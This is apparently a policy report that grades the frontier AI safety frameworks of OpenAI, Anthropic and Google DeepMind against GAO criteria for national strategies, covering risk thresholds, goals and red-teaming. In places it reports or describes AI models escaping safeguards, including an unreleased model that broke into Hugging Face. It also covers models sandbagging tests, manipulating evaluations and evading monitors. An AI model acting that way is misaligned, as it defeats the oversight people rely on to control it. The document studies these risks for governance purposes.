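OpenAI addresses this element in a section of its framework on why it was updating the document, which describes four changes. Stronger models would need safeguards that take more planning, and more frequent releases would need tests that staff can run quickly. More companies were building advanced models, which made it more important to share ideas, and OpenAI had learned from a year of experience. OpenAI is specific about the first change, saying that its tests had so far found its models too weak to pose severe risks even without safeguards, and that it expected this to end soon.

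Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic says it dropped this promise out of concern about pausing alone, a situation that it says has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. An auditor might prefer a reason based on something that had already happened, but the explanation is explicit enough for a reader to dispute.

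Google DeepMind partially addresses the element. It explains that its new lower tier of thresholds is meant to catch significant risks that could appear before a model reaches the main thresholds. The framework's overview also says that the company may change its approach as research develops. But neither passage identifies a law, an incident or a test result that led to the April 2026 version. Google DeepMind, too, might have received full credit under GAO's 2004 rule.

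These marks show only whether a company gave its reasons, so a bad reason can get full credit. Anthropic gets full credit for explaining a change that many critics consider a step backwards. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year, urges Anthropic to reverse the part of the change that weakened its promises to pause.

### Objections to using public standards

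Auditors can fairly assess a company's policy even if it is "voluntary", as Anthropic describes its own. GAO's characteristics are desirable but not required for most government strategies too, and an auditor can report that a document has no deadlines without accusing anyone of breaking a rule. The companies also invite outside judgment. OpenAI says that its framework describes how it will "show externally that the safeguards are sufficient". Anthropic suggests that auditors and standards organisations could review developers' safety arguments and enforce high standards through voluntary schemes. The policies are also becoming less voluntary, since California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

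A better version of this objection is that grading punishes the companies that publish, since a company with no policy gives its critics nothing to quote. The remedy is to grade companies without a policy as well. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that promised a policy after the Seoul summit and had not published one, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. By GAO's criteria, a company without a policy addresses none of the six characteristics, so it can't score higher than one that published a weak policy.

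Secrecy is a more serious problem. A detailed account of how a company tests whether its models can help make biological weapons could help someone build one, and a full description of its security would be useful to thieves. GAO accepts a broad public description of a classified risk analysis. A company can likewise say that an analysis exists, what it covers and roughly what it found. Anthropic's rules for Risk Reports come close to this standard. The company will disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason for it. The reasons it lists include legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy.

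Most of GAO's elements need no such protection. Knowing the title of the officer who approves a release or the date of the next review does not help an attacker. A budget is more sensitive, because competitors could learn something from the exact number of chips a company sets aside for safety work. The company could publish a range or a share of its total instead.

Secrecy limits what a grader can conclude, however. GAO read the classified Iraq documents, so it knew that they didn't contain the missing costs either. Someone grading a company usually can't tell whether it has no plan or a private one. "Not addressed" therefore means only that the company has not published a plan.

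The companies themselves mainly cite uncertainty to explain why their policies lack detail. Anthropic says that it can't yet give highly specific details of the tests that will show whether a model has passed a threshold, or of the safeguards the model will then need. It prefers to require a strong argument for safety and leave the form of the argument open. Google DeepMind likewise says that it may wait until a model reaches a threshold to choose specific safeguards. This concern is reasonable because a test that is difficult for one year's models can be trivial for the next year's, and a policy full of obsolete tests wouldn't protect anyone.

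But GAO's criteria allow for this. A strategy should state clearly what results it aims for and give the people carrying it out some freedom in how to reach them. It should also describe where its measures fall short. A company that can't yet specify a safeguard can still say who will choose it, what they must consider and when they must decide. Anthropic admits that its flexible approach has a drawback, since one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

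The Iraq review also suggests that uncertain plans need more explanation. The original plan assumed that Iraq would be safe enough for reconstruction, that American projects would restore oil, electricity and water to prewar levels, and that Iraq and foreign donors would help to pay. Violence, damaged infrastructure and a shortage of money undermined all three assumptions, but the official goal stayed the same, and GAO concluded that it was unclear how the United States would reach that goal. If a policy states its assumptions, readers can notice when one fails.

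Finally, a chief executive can tell a team what to do, while the White House has to coordinate departments with their own budgets, along with states, private firms and allies. GAO's criteria on roles and coordination address that problem, which companies don't face in the same way. But the same difference is a reason to apply some of the other criteria more strictly to companies. The White House cyber office could point to other agencies' budgets when it declined to estimate costs. A company's leaders set the budget, so they are much better placed to say what they will spend on safety.

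A company needs written roles even if it has one boss. GAO found that delays in Iraq's reconstruction sometimes came from disagreements among American agencies, contractors and Iraqi officials, including one over whether to build with brick or concrete. People within a company may disagree about whether to delay a profitable product. Anthropic acknowledges that work on its safety roadmap can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". If a policy doesn't specify who settles such conflicts, outsiders can't tell whether the safety team has any power.

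The comparison fails in one respect, because a company controls its own models but has no authority over its competitors, and some dangers depend on all of them. Google DeepMind says that some of its safeguards would reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. The grader can't blame a company for what its rivals do, but can fairly ask what the company expects of them and what it will do if they fall short. GAO asked much the same of the Iraq strategy, which relied on foreign donors and the Iraqi government without specifying what they were expected to pay.

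### Existing scorecards

Researchers were grading these policies almost as soon as companies began to write them. Before the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues compared companies' statements with 42 safety practices proposed by the British government. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) then assessed Anthropic's first policy against British government guidance. This approach resembles an audit because a public body set the standard, but it depended on one government's early view of a quickly changing field.

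*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) proposed a more general method. It assesses whether a policy would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders could verify that. The rubric divides these questions into seven criteria and 21 indicators, and graders give each criterion a grade from A to F. They could fill in a survey, revise their grades after a workshop, or carry out an audit with access to confidential information and staff.

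Alaga and colleagues published the rubric without grades for any company. They acknowledged that many criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders may struggle to tell six grades apart. The rubric also gives every criterion equal weight, although some probably matter more.

SaferAI's scorecard is much more detailed. Stelling and colleagues took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and applied them to twelve companies. That produced 780 scores, each with quotations and reasons. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

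| Company | SaferAI's overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also combined the best scores that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all of these practices would score 51%. This is evidence against the claim that better policies are impossible for now, because some company has already written each part, though it doesn't show that one company could easily do everything at once.

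SaferAI gave these low scores against a standard it chose as something to aspire to, based on industries with decades of practice. On its scale, a company that addresses a criterion moderately well gets 50% for it. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since completely rewritten. SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, which came third.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers much more than policies. Its July 2026 edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to June 3. Seven outside experts graded each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts had published material and survey answers from five of the companies.

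| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Only four of the 37 indicators concern the policies, and they cover the same four subjects as SaferAI's groups. Yet Anthropic's B- would be a respectable university grade, while its 34% sounds like a clear failure. Part of the gap may come from the new version of Anthropic's policy, but the scales also differ, so a reader shouldn't convert one score into the other.

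The choice of evidence can change how companies rank. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute put Google DeepMind ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's policy contained more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's used more optional wording. Other scorecards also count things like safety research. The adapted GAO method covers only policies and their supporting documents, so it too will score a company that writes firm commitments above one that does good work but describes it vaguely.

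GAO's criteria mainly add questions about money and time. None of SaferAI's four groups is devoted to what safety work costs, and the Future of Life Institute lists no indicator for safety budgets, staffing or deadlines. A company that promises to attack its own safeguards before every release, and describes the method well, could score highly for that promise even if it had assigned two people to work that needs twenty. GAO's criteria would have a grader ask who does the work, how many people that is, what they cost and when they must finish. The criteria also require a grader to check how a company's documents fit together, which matters more now that Anthropic has moved so much detail out of its main policy.

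The other scorecards are better for judging whether a plan makes sense. Alaga and colleagues ask whether evidence supports the claim that a policy would keep risks acceptable, and whether the policy leaves a margin of safety in case a test misses something. SaferAI checks whether a company has ways to find dangers that nobody has listed yet. The Future of Life Institute examines what companies do, including how they test their models and treat whistleblowers. GAO's criteria cover very little of this. A company could name its officers, publish its budget and meet its deadlines while relying on safeguards that any determined user can get around.

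GAO saw a similar gap in Iraq. It found that the strategy had a clear purpose and described American goals comprehensively, but in the same review it reported that the insurgency was becoming more lethal and that essential services were still below prewar levels.

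## Purpose, scope and risk identification

GAO's first two characteristics deal with why a strategy exists, what it covers and which dangers it addresses. Companies ought to do well on both, since they know more about their own models than anyone else.

All three graded policies have a clear purpose. OpenAI describes its framework as its approach to tracking and preparing for model abilities that create new risks of severe harm. Anthropic wants its policy to guide decisions about development and release, and to ensure that the benefits of its models outweigh their downsides. Google DeepMind sets out a process that runs from identifying severe risks to deciding whether to accept them. In 2004, Yim gave no credit for purpose to the Weapons of Mass Destruction strategy, which offered little beyond a need to counter the threat "in all of its dimensions". All three company policies are more specific.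 They differ more on how severe a catastrophe has to be before the policy applies.

### How bad is catastrophic?

OpenAI defines "severe harm" in a footnote as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A reader can apply this definition to a case without asking the company what it meant. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get the attention they deserve, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms.

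OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, sets a much lower threshold than its Preparedness Framework. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An accident that killed 500 people and injured few others would count under the Frontier Governance Framework but not under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

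Anthropic sets no numerical threshold for "catastrophic risk". It uses the term in its plain meaning, for the worst harms that advanced AI could do, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves definitions with specific thresholds, like California's, to separate documents. The plain meaning is clear for extreme cases but not for the ones in between. The attacks of September 11 killed nearly 3,000 people, enough to meet OpenAI's definition, but historians could disagree about whether they fundamentally destabilized global systems. Anthropic is more precise only in a footnote on new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, where it is concerned with events at least as bad as COVID-19.

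Google DeepMind's weapons threshold refers to harm "at severe scale", a phrase with no number of deaths or dollars in it.

### Models used only inside the company

A model can do damage before its release, because someone might steal it or it might sabotage the company's own work. An auditor would therefore check whether each policy covers models that only staff can use.

OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, major changes to how people can use an existing model, and updates that prove unexpectedly capable. It also covers agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially advance what AI can do, including "significant" ones used only inside the company. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model in development could pose a severe risk before release, the company picks a point at which the framework starts to apply to it. The Safety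 Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

A rule that depends on forecasts fails when the forecasts are wrong. OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face. According to The Next Web, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, and had not extended it to every run that used tools. Monitoring is separate from coverage by the framework, but both required the company to guess correctly which models were dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of several leading developers, not just OpenAI, after their models escaped safeguards during testing.

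Anthropic must cover all its publicly released models in each Risk Report. It must also include an internal model if it determines that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. It must include any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research regardless of that determination, so a bad forecast is less likely to keep a risky model out of the report.

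Anthropic's rule for internal models doesn't mention weapons. Suppose the company kept in house a model that was far better than its predecessors at designing pathogens but no better at research or deception. The policy would not require a Risk Report to cover that model until its release, though someone could steal the model and use it before then.

Google DeepMind reviews its safeguards against weapons misuse only before external releases, but in September 2025 it extended its reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for automated research. All three companies therefore cover some internal use, mostly where they are concerned about the model's own behavior or its effect on research.

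### Who wrote the policies

GAO also looks for an account of how officials produced a strategy and whom they consulted. Four of the seven strategies Yim reviewed had nothing on this. The National Strategy for Homeland Security gave a good account, listing the many parties officials had consulted.

OpenAI gives a partial account of its sources. It draws on its own research and, "where appropriate", on feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. It also credits Meta's policy with helping to shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track, and says its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. But OpenAI doesn't name the outside experts or describe what they recommended, so a reader can't tell whether a virologist reviewed the biological threshold.

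Anthropic is clearer about its own officials. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. A public log lists the changes in each version, sometimes with little explanation. In May 2026, for instance, Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" without saying what the old wording had missed. It also doesn't name any outside experts on the thresholds.

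### Choosing which threats to list

A risk assessment normally starts with a list of threats and a reason for each entry. OpenAI has the best explanation of how it chooses. It tracks a risk closely if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the model's ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm would be severe by the company's definition.
- The outcome would be new, meaning that nobody could achieve it with the tools of, say, 2021.
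- The harm would be immediate, or there would be no feasible way to put it right.

The measurement criterion makes sense for a company that needs to know when to act, but it can also lead the company to rank a danger lower because it is hard to study. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower tier, its "Research Categories", partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. The company considers nuclear risks serious enough to prioritize in its research, but it has no capability threshold for them.

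Persuasion, which had thresholds in the 2023 version, is no longer on either list. OpenAI argues that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and that the risks don't fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, is unconvinced and argues that OpenAI remains responsible even though society may well need to respond. An auditor would probably agree, because a risk assessment should list a danger even if others must deal with most of it. OpenAI's point about severity is stronger, since a company that sets a high bar should apply it consistently. However, Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, so at least one company thinks the subject belongs in such a policy. OpenAI also covers manipulation in its legal document, where it calls its approach exploratory.

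Anthropic leaves the criteria for choosing threats to its Risk Reports. Its policy lists four thresholds that every report must consider, none of them for cyberattacks. Anthropic says it wants to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, but doesn't explain why cyberattacks are not among them. Both other companies set thresholds for cyberattacks, and in September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the higher of its two. An auditor would expect the policy to explain the omission, at least briefly.

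A list can also miss dangers that nobody has thought of. A company could look for them by asking testers to explore a new model without a set list of harms, and by investigating anything odd. Stelling and colleagues found almost no commitments of this kind. Most of the twelve companies they assessed scored near zero on identifying previously unknown risks, because their policies focus on categories chosen in advance.

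OpenAI's 2023 framework included a process for finding unknown kinds of catastrophic risk. The nearest equivalent in the current version is a promise to review the tracked categories periodically, or when the company learns something significant. This is weaker because it doesn't commit the company to searching for unknown risks.

After the Hugging Face breach, Pachocki told reporters to "expect the unexpected" from AI, as The Next Web reported. The Preparedness Framework had described a similar danger more than a year earlier. Its cybersecurity entry warned that a model able to act on its own for long periods might get around OpenAI's sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) and monitoring, and so undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI had identified the right threat but misjudged which model could carry it out. Better estimates of each model's abilities might have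 prevented that mistake, but a better search for unknown risks wouldn't have.

### The biological weapons thresholds

Each company has a threshold for models that help people without much expertise to make weapons that already exist. The table compares their wording.

| | OpenAI ("High") | Anthropic (known weapons) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | People with low to medium resources |
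| What they can do with it | Create known biological or chemical threats | Create or obtain such weapons, and deploy them | Cause more harm in scenarios the company has prepared |
| Compared with what | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated | A world without generative AI |
| How much harm | Not stated in the threshold itself | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | "Severe scale" |

OpenAI's threshold concerns creating a weapon, while Anthropic's concerns both creating and using one. Many attackers would find it harder to spread a pathogen than to grow it. A model that could help only with growing a pathogen might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

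The baseline matters more as time passes. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, so the model's help counts even if a free model now offers everyone the same help. A model meets Anthropic's threshold if it can "significantly help". If a reviewer took that to mean help beyond what people can already get elsewhere, the threshold would become harder to reach each time a competitor released a stronger model. Anthropic could prevent this reading by stating a baseline, as it does for new kinds of weapons, where it suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

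The thresholds for new weapons differ too. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to equipment and complete the whole process of making a biological weapon without human help. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it can replace the expert for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. If a model let a leading virologist design a new pathogen but was useless to a team without one, it would reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Anthropic describes the attackers in more detail, which gives testers a better idea of whom to imitate.

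OpenAI's category covers both biological and chemical weapons, but according to a footnote, the company will prioritize biological tests and treat the results as indicators for the whole category, on the grounds that biological attacks could be more severe. This leaves a gap, because a model could be much better at chemistry than at biology, and these tests might not reveal it.

### The loss-of-control thresholds

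Loss of control is harder to describe than a weapon, and the three companies have taken quite different approaches.

Anthropic's threshold depends on both a model's capabilities and the role and access the company gives it. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to pursue goals and deceive. Together, these must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The same model could be below the threshold when answering customers' questions and above it when helping to run the company's research. This is sensible, because a deceptive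 model can't do much without access to anything important.

"Plausible" is also a low bar, which makes the threshold cautious. But nobody can observe the odds of a later catastrophe, so two reviewers could disagree about whether an act of sabotage had raised them "substantially".

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for loss of control. The closest is its threshold for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI connects with the risk of losing human control. OpenAI treats three related model abilities as subjects for research: acting for long periods without human direction, surviving and copying itself while resisting shutdown, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI says the threat models for the first two aren't mature enough for thresholds.

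OpenAI's legal document does set thresholds, in three tiers. A Tier 2 model roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, works alone for extended periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out that it will escape human control. These descriptions are more concrete than Anthropic's, but OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. Under the rule for legal documents, the thresholds are reported alongside the verdict on the Preparedness Framework but don't change it.

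In February 2025, Google DeepMind set its threshold at a model stealthy enough, and aware enough of its situation, that without further safeguards the company could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Later that year, it also began to treat loss of control as a danger of automated research. Like OpenAI's tiers, its threshold is based on the model's abilities, and it gives less weight than Anthropic's to what the model can access.

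### Weak safeguards and unreliable tests

GAO expects a risk assessment to cover vulnerabilities as well as threats. For an AI company, the main vulnerabilities are ways around its own safeguards. OpenAI requires a Safeguards Report that describes each way a severe harm could occur, the safeguards against it, how well they work, and the risk that remains. Anthropic requires its Risk Reports to discuss how well its safeguards work.

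Anthropic was also unusually frank about accepting a vulnerability, though outsiders may disagree with its reasoning. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Its stated reason was that weapons misuse would more likely come from many users finding a way past a model's restrictions than from an employee stealing the model.

The three policies discuss the quality of their data fairly well, which the seven strategies GAO graded in 2004 mostly did not. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower limit on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It also considers "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Google DeepMind acknowledges the limits of its testers' efforts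 and the subjectivity of its assessments.

OpenAI explains in its legal document that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. That is a good rule for a company that doesn't trust its own tests, and an auditor would like to see it in the Preparedness Framework too.

### Likelihood, severity and risk tolerance

The policies are weakest on how likely a catastrophe is. GAO's December 2024 review of federal agencies' assessments of AI's risks to critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, shows what it expects here. The agencies had sent their assessments to the Department of Homeland Security as required, but GAO found that none fully evaluated the level of risk, because none included a measurement that reflected both the magnitude of the harm and its probability. As a result, no agency could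 fully match its safeguards to its risks. GAO recommended that the department improve its guidance, and the department agreed.

The companies' policies have much the same gap. OpenAI defines the magnitude of severe harm but gives no probability. It associates its High biological threshold with a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks, without estimating how likely they were before or how large the increase would be. OpenAI reports in its legal document that it estimates both the severity and probability of weapons, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but it publishes neither the estimates nor the level of risk it would accept.

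Anthropic commits to analysing the risk that remains after safeguards, for each threat and overall. It must then explain whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. This approach sets no upper limit on risk, so if the company came to expect larger benefits, it could accept a larger chance of catastrophe without changing the policy. Google DeepMind asks whether the remaining risk is "acceptable" and also sets no numerical limit.

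A risk tolerance would set that limit. Stelling and colleagues want companies to express it as a probability and a severity. All twelve companies scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions, either numerical or verbal. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy but still states no tolerance, and OpenAI's policy has not changed.

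In this invented example of what the policies leave out, a company announces that it will not release a model that adds more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack killing over 1,000 people. Its staff estimate that ten groups a year will seriously seek the model's help with such an attack, that one group in 50 will get past the safeguards, and that the help will add 1 in 1,000 to that group's chance of success. Multiplying the three gives an added chance of 2 in 10,000 per year, twice the limit. The company must hold the model back until its safeguards let through no more than one group in 100.

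None of these numbers comes from a real company, and a critic would object to them for that reason. Nobody knows how many groups want to carry out such an attack, or how much a model would help them. If there were a hundred groups instead of ten, the risk would be ten times higher. No AI-assisted attack on this scale has happened, so unlike with aircraft accidents, there is no record to check the estimates against. A precise-looking result could give executives more confidence than the evidence supports, and staff under pressure to release a model could adjust a guess until it gave the result they wanted.

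Anthropic's experience supports this objection. Its threshold for automated research is the most numerical in its policy, and the company had to revise it in April and July 2026, conceding that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Stelling and colleagues give two reasons to state a tolerance anyway. A company that sets no explicit limit still accepts some level of risk when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders can't see that level. A stated limit also lets outsiders see when a company lowers its standards. In the invented example, changing the limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would be front-page news, whereas a company can relax its idea of "acceptable" risk without anyone noticing.

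The reply is stronger than the objection, provided that companies publish ranges and the assumptions behind them. An estimate of "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000" is openly imprecise but far more informative than "low". Publishing the assumptions also shows which one matters most, so that experts on terrorism could challenge the number of groups and security researchers could challenge the claim about safeguards. OpenAI already estimates probabilities, so uncertainty alone can't explain why it doesn't publish them.

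A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices still wouldn't close this gap. It would score only 28% for analysing and evaluating risk, compared with 75% for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while some methods for analysing AI risks are still being developed. Unfinished methods are a fair excuse for publishing a rough estimate, but a weaker excuse for publishing no estimate at all.

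### The verdicts

Each policy partially addresses both characteristics under the adapted criteria. OpenAI comes closest to full credit on purpose and scope because it defines severe harm numerically. On risk assessment, OpenAI has the clearest method for choosing threats, while Anthropic gives a more careful description of how a model might cause a catastrophe from inside a company. The lack of a stated risk tolerance will count under goals, where risk tolerance takes the place of a strategy's end-state, so the verdicts on risk assessment are based on the other gaps.

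| Policy | Purpose, scope and methodology | Problem definition and risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | **Partially addressed.** Clear purpose, reasons for the current version and approval process; "catastrophic risk" has only its plain meaning, and the rule for internal models omits weapons | **Partially addressed.** Detailed threat models and frank about the limits of tests; no cyber threshold, no process for finding unknown risks and no requirement to estimate likelihood |
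| OpenAI | **Partially addressed.** Severe harm defined in deaths and dollars, and coverage set out case by case; little about whom the company consulted | **Partially addressed.** Five stated criteria for choosing threats, and tests treated as lower limits; no loss-of-control threshold and no published likelihoods |
| Google DeepMind | **Partially addressed.** Clear purpose and risk areas; only part of the reason for the April 2026 version, and no figure for "severe scale" | **Partially addressed.** Covers manipulation and misalignment as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and admits that its judgements are partly subjective; its weapons threshold turns on expected harm without giving a likelihood or an amount |

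## Goals, deadlines and performance measures

GAO's third characteristic covers what an organisation will do about a danger, by what date, and how outsiders can tell whether it worked. None of the eleven government strategies described earlier got full credit for it. Anthropic starts with an advantage over OpenAI and Google DeepMind because its policy requires it to maintain the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

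### What auditors want from a measure

The Government Performance and Results Act requires federal agencies to express their goals in "an objective, quantifiable, and measurable form" and to describe how they will verify the results, according to GAO's guide to the annual plans agencies write under the Act. GAO's *Tax Administration* (2002) sets out a fuller test with nine attributes and applies it to 53 measures by which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) held its managers accountable during the tax filing season.

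| Attribute | What GAO looks for |
|---|---|
| Linkage | The measure fits the organisation's goals, and staff know about it |
| Clarity | The name and definition match the way staff calculate the figure |
| Measurable target | The measure has a numerical goal |
| Objectivity | The measure is reasonably free from bias and manipulation |
| Reliability | The measure gives the same result under similar conditions |
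| Core program activities | The measures cover the program's main work |
| Limited overlap | Each measure adds information that the others don't |
| Balance | The whole set of measures covers all the organisation's priorities |
| Governmentwide priorities | Each measure covers a priority such as quality, timeliness or cost |

Two of the IRS's measures show how performance measures can go wrong. One was the percentage of callers who reached a representative within a set time. The formula excluded people who heard a busy signal or hung up, even though they had received the worst service. The other was the number of tax returns filed electronically. The IRS cut its target from 42 million to 40 million when midyear figures showed that the agency would fall short. GAO objected that changing the target made the measure less objective.

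An auditor also needs a deadline and a baseline, which is the level before the work began. The nine attributes include neither, but GAO's list for national strategies includes milestones. GAO also noted that the IRS was still collecting baseline figures for some measures to set targets.

This invented example has all of these features. A company wants to make its filters against weapons questions harder to get around. In January, its testers' attack software takes 30 hours on average to find a method that works, and the company aims to raise that to 120 hours by July. It hides the test questions from the staff who build the filters, and it uses the same attack software both times because better software would make improved filters look worse. It also tracks how many harmless biology questions the filters block, so that nobody can reach 120 hours by blocking everything. The average time is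 an outcome measure, whereas the number of days the testers spent attacking the filters would be an output measure.

If a performance measure lacks one of the nine attributes, GAO sees room for possible improvement, but not necessarily a weakness. GAO's own measures have also had problems. *Four People Performance Measures* (2009), by GAO's inspector general, found that GAO calculated staff survey scores without counting employees who felt unable to judge, which changed one score by 13 percentage points. GAO had also published two annual reports without disclosing that it had changed how it measured staff development, so readers couldn't properly compare one year with another.

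### Anthropic's ten goals

Anthropic (2026) sets goals in four areas: security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (making sure that models behave as intended) and public policy. The roadmap and its archive contain ten goals in all. The table gives the status of each as of the latest update, on October 19.

| Goal | Target date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29; closed May 5 without a new goal |
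| "Moonshot" security research | First April 1, then May 15 and September 30, 2026 | Closed; "broadly achieved" |
| Roadmap for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Declared fulfilled July 8 |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired October 19, partly achieved |
| Internal red-teaming | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6, 2026 |
| Proposal on outside evaluators | December 15, 2026 | Open |
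| Automated attack investigations | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Monitoring of internal AI development | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | Open |
| Security improvements across the company | July 1, 2027 | Open |

Anthropic keeps good records of these goals. Its *Previous goals* (2026) gives each closed goal's old wording and target date and, for most goals, how confident the company was of meeting them. A separate log lists twelve updates, including one that corrects a mistyped deadline. Few government agencies do as well. GAO recently examined four federal agencies and found that none had fully implemented new requirements for reviewing progress toward their goals.

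But Anthropic chooses the goals and decides whether it has met them. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund compare this to a student grading their own homework. They still think the roadmap is valuable, because concrete near-term goals make it easier to judge how realistic the company's plans are.

As with the White House cyber office's initiatives, readers wouldn't learn much about safety from the number of goals finished on time. They would need to know what each goal achieved.

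### Internal red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking your own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic already had a "bug bounty" program, with hundreds of participants, that paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, or ways to get a model past its restrictions. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal red-teaming method at least as good as all the participants combined at getting past its filters for chemical and biological weapons. It was only moderately confident of succeeding because this was a research problem.

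Anthropic finished almost three months early. Its automated system attacked three generations of filters using eight questions from bounties Anthropic had run between April 20 and September 11. In the 24 resulting comparisons, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

This is the best of the ten goals by GAO's attributes. It had a date and a baseline, and Anthropic decided in advance that the test would be whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties. It was also clearly linked to the policy, which lists better internal red-teaming among the company's plans for models that can automate research.

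The result depends on Anthropic's own judgement of what counts as "more substantial". The comparison also covers only the best submission on each question, so it doesn't show how many different weaknesses each side found. That number matters because an attacker needs only one weakness that the company has missed. Anthropic reported results for its biological filters, although the goal covered chemical weapons too. It plans to publish a longer account, which may settle some of these issues.

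A bigger limitation is that the goal measured how good Anthropic is at attacking its filters rather than how good the filters are. The company could meet this goal while its filters stayed the same or got worse. But Anthropic could fairly easily produce an outcome measure with the new system. The system attacked three generations of filters, so Anthropic could report whether each generation took longer to beat than the last, then set a target for the next one.

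Even that measure would miss conversations that the filters never checked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people working through outside vendors used models without this protection. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so the only way to find exchanges the filters would have flagged was to go back to the raw transcripts. GAO's attribute on core activities applies here, since a company that relies on filters should also measure how much of its traffic goes through them. None of the roadmap's goals has such a measure.

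### The data retention goal

Some of Anthropic's customers have "zero data retention", meaning the company doesn't keep their conversations. This protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic wanted better principles for deciding which customers should get it and how to keep such use safe as models improve.

Anthropic's goal was to write a comprehensive internal report by April 1, 2026, and it finished on March 29. It had also promised to either publish a new goal within six weeks of finishing or announce that it wouldn't. On May 5, within the six weeks, it announced that it would not publish a new goal.

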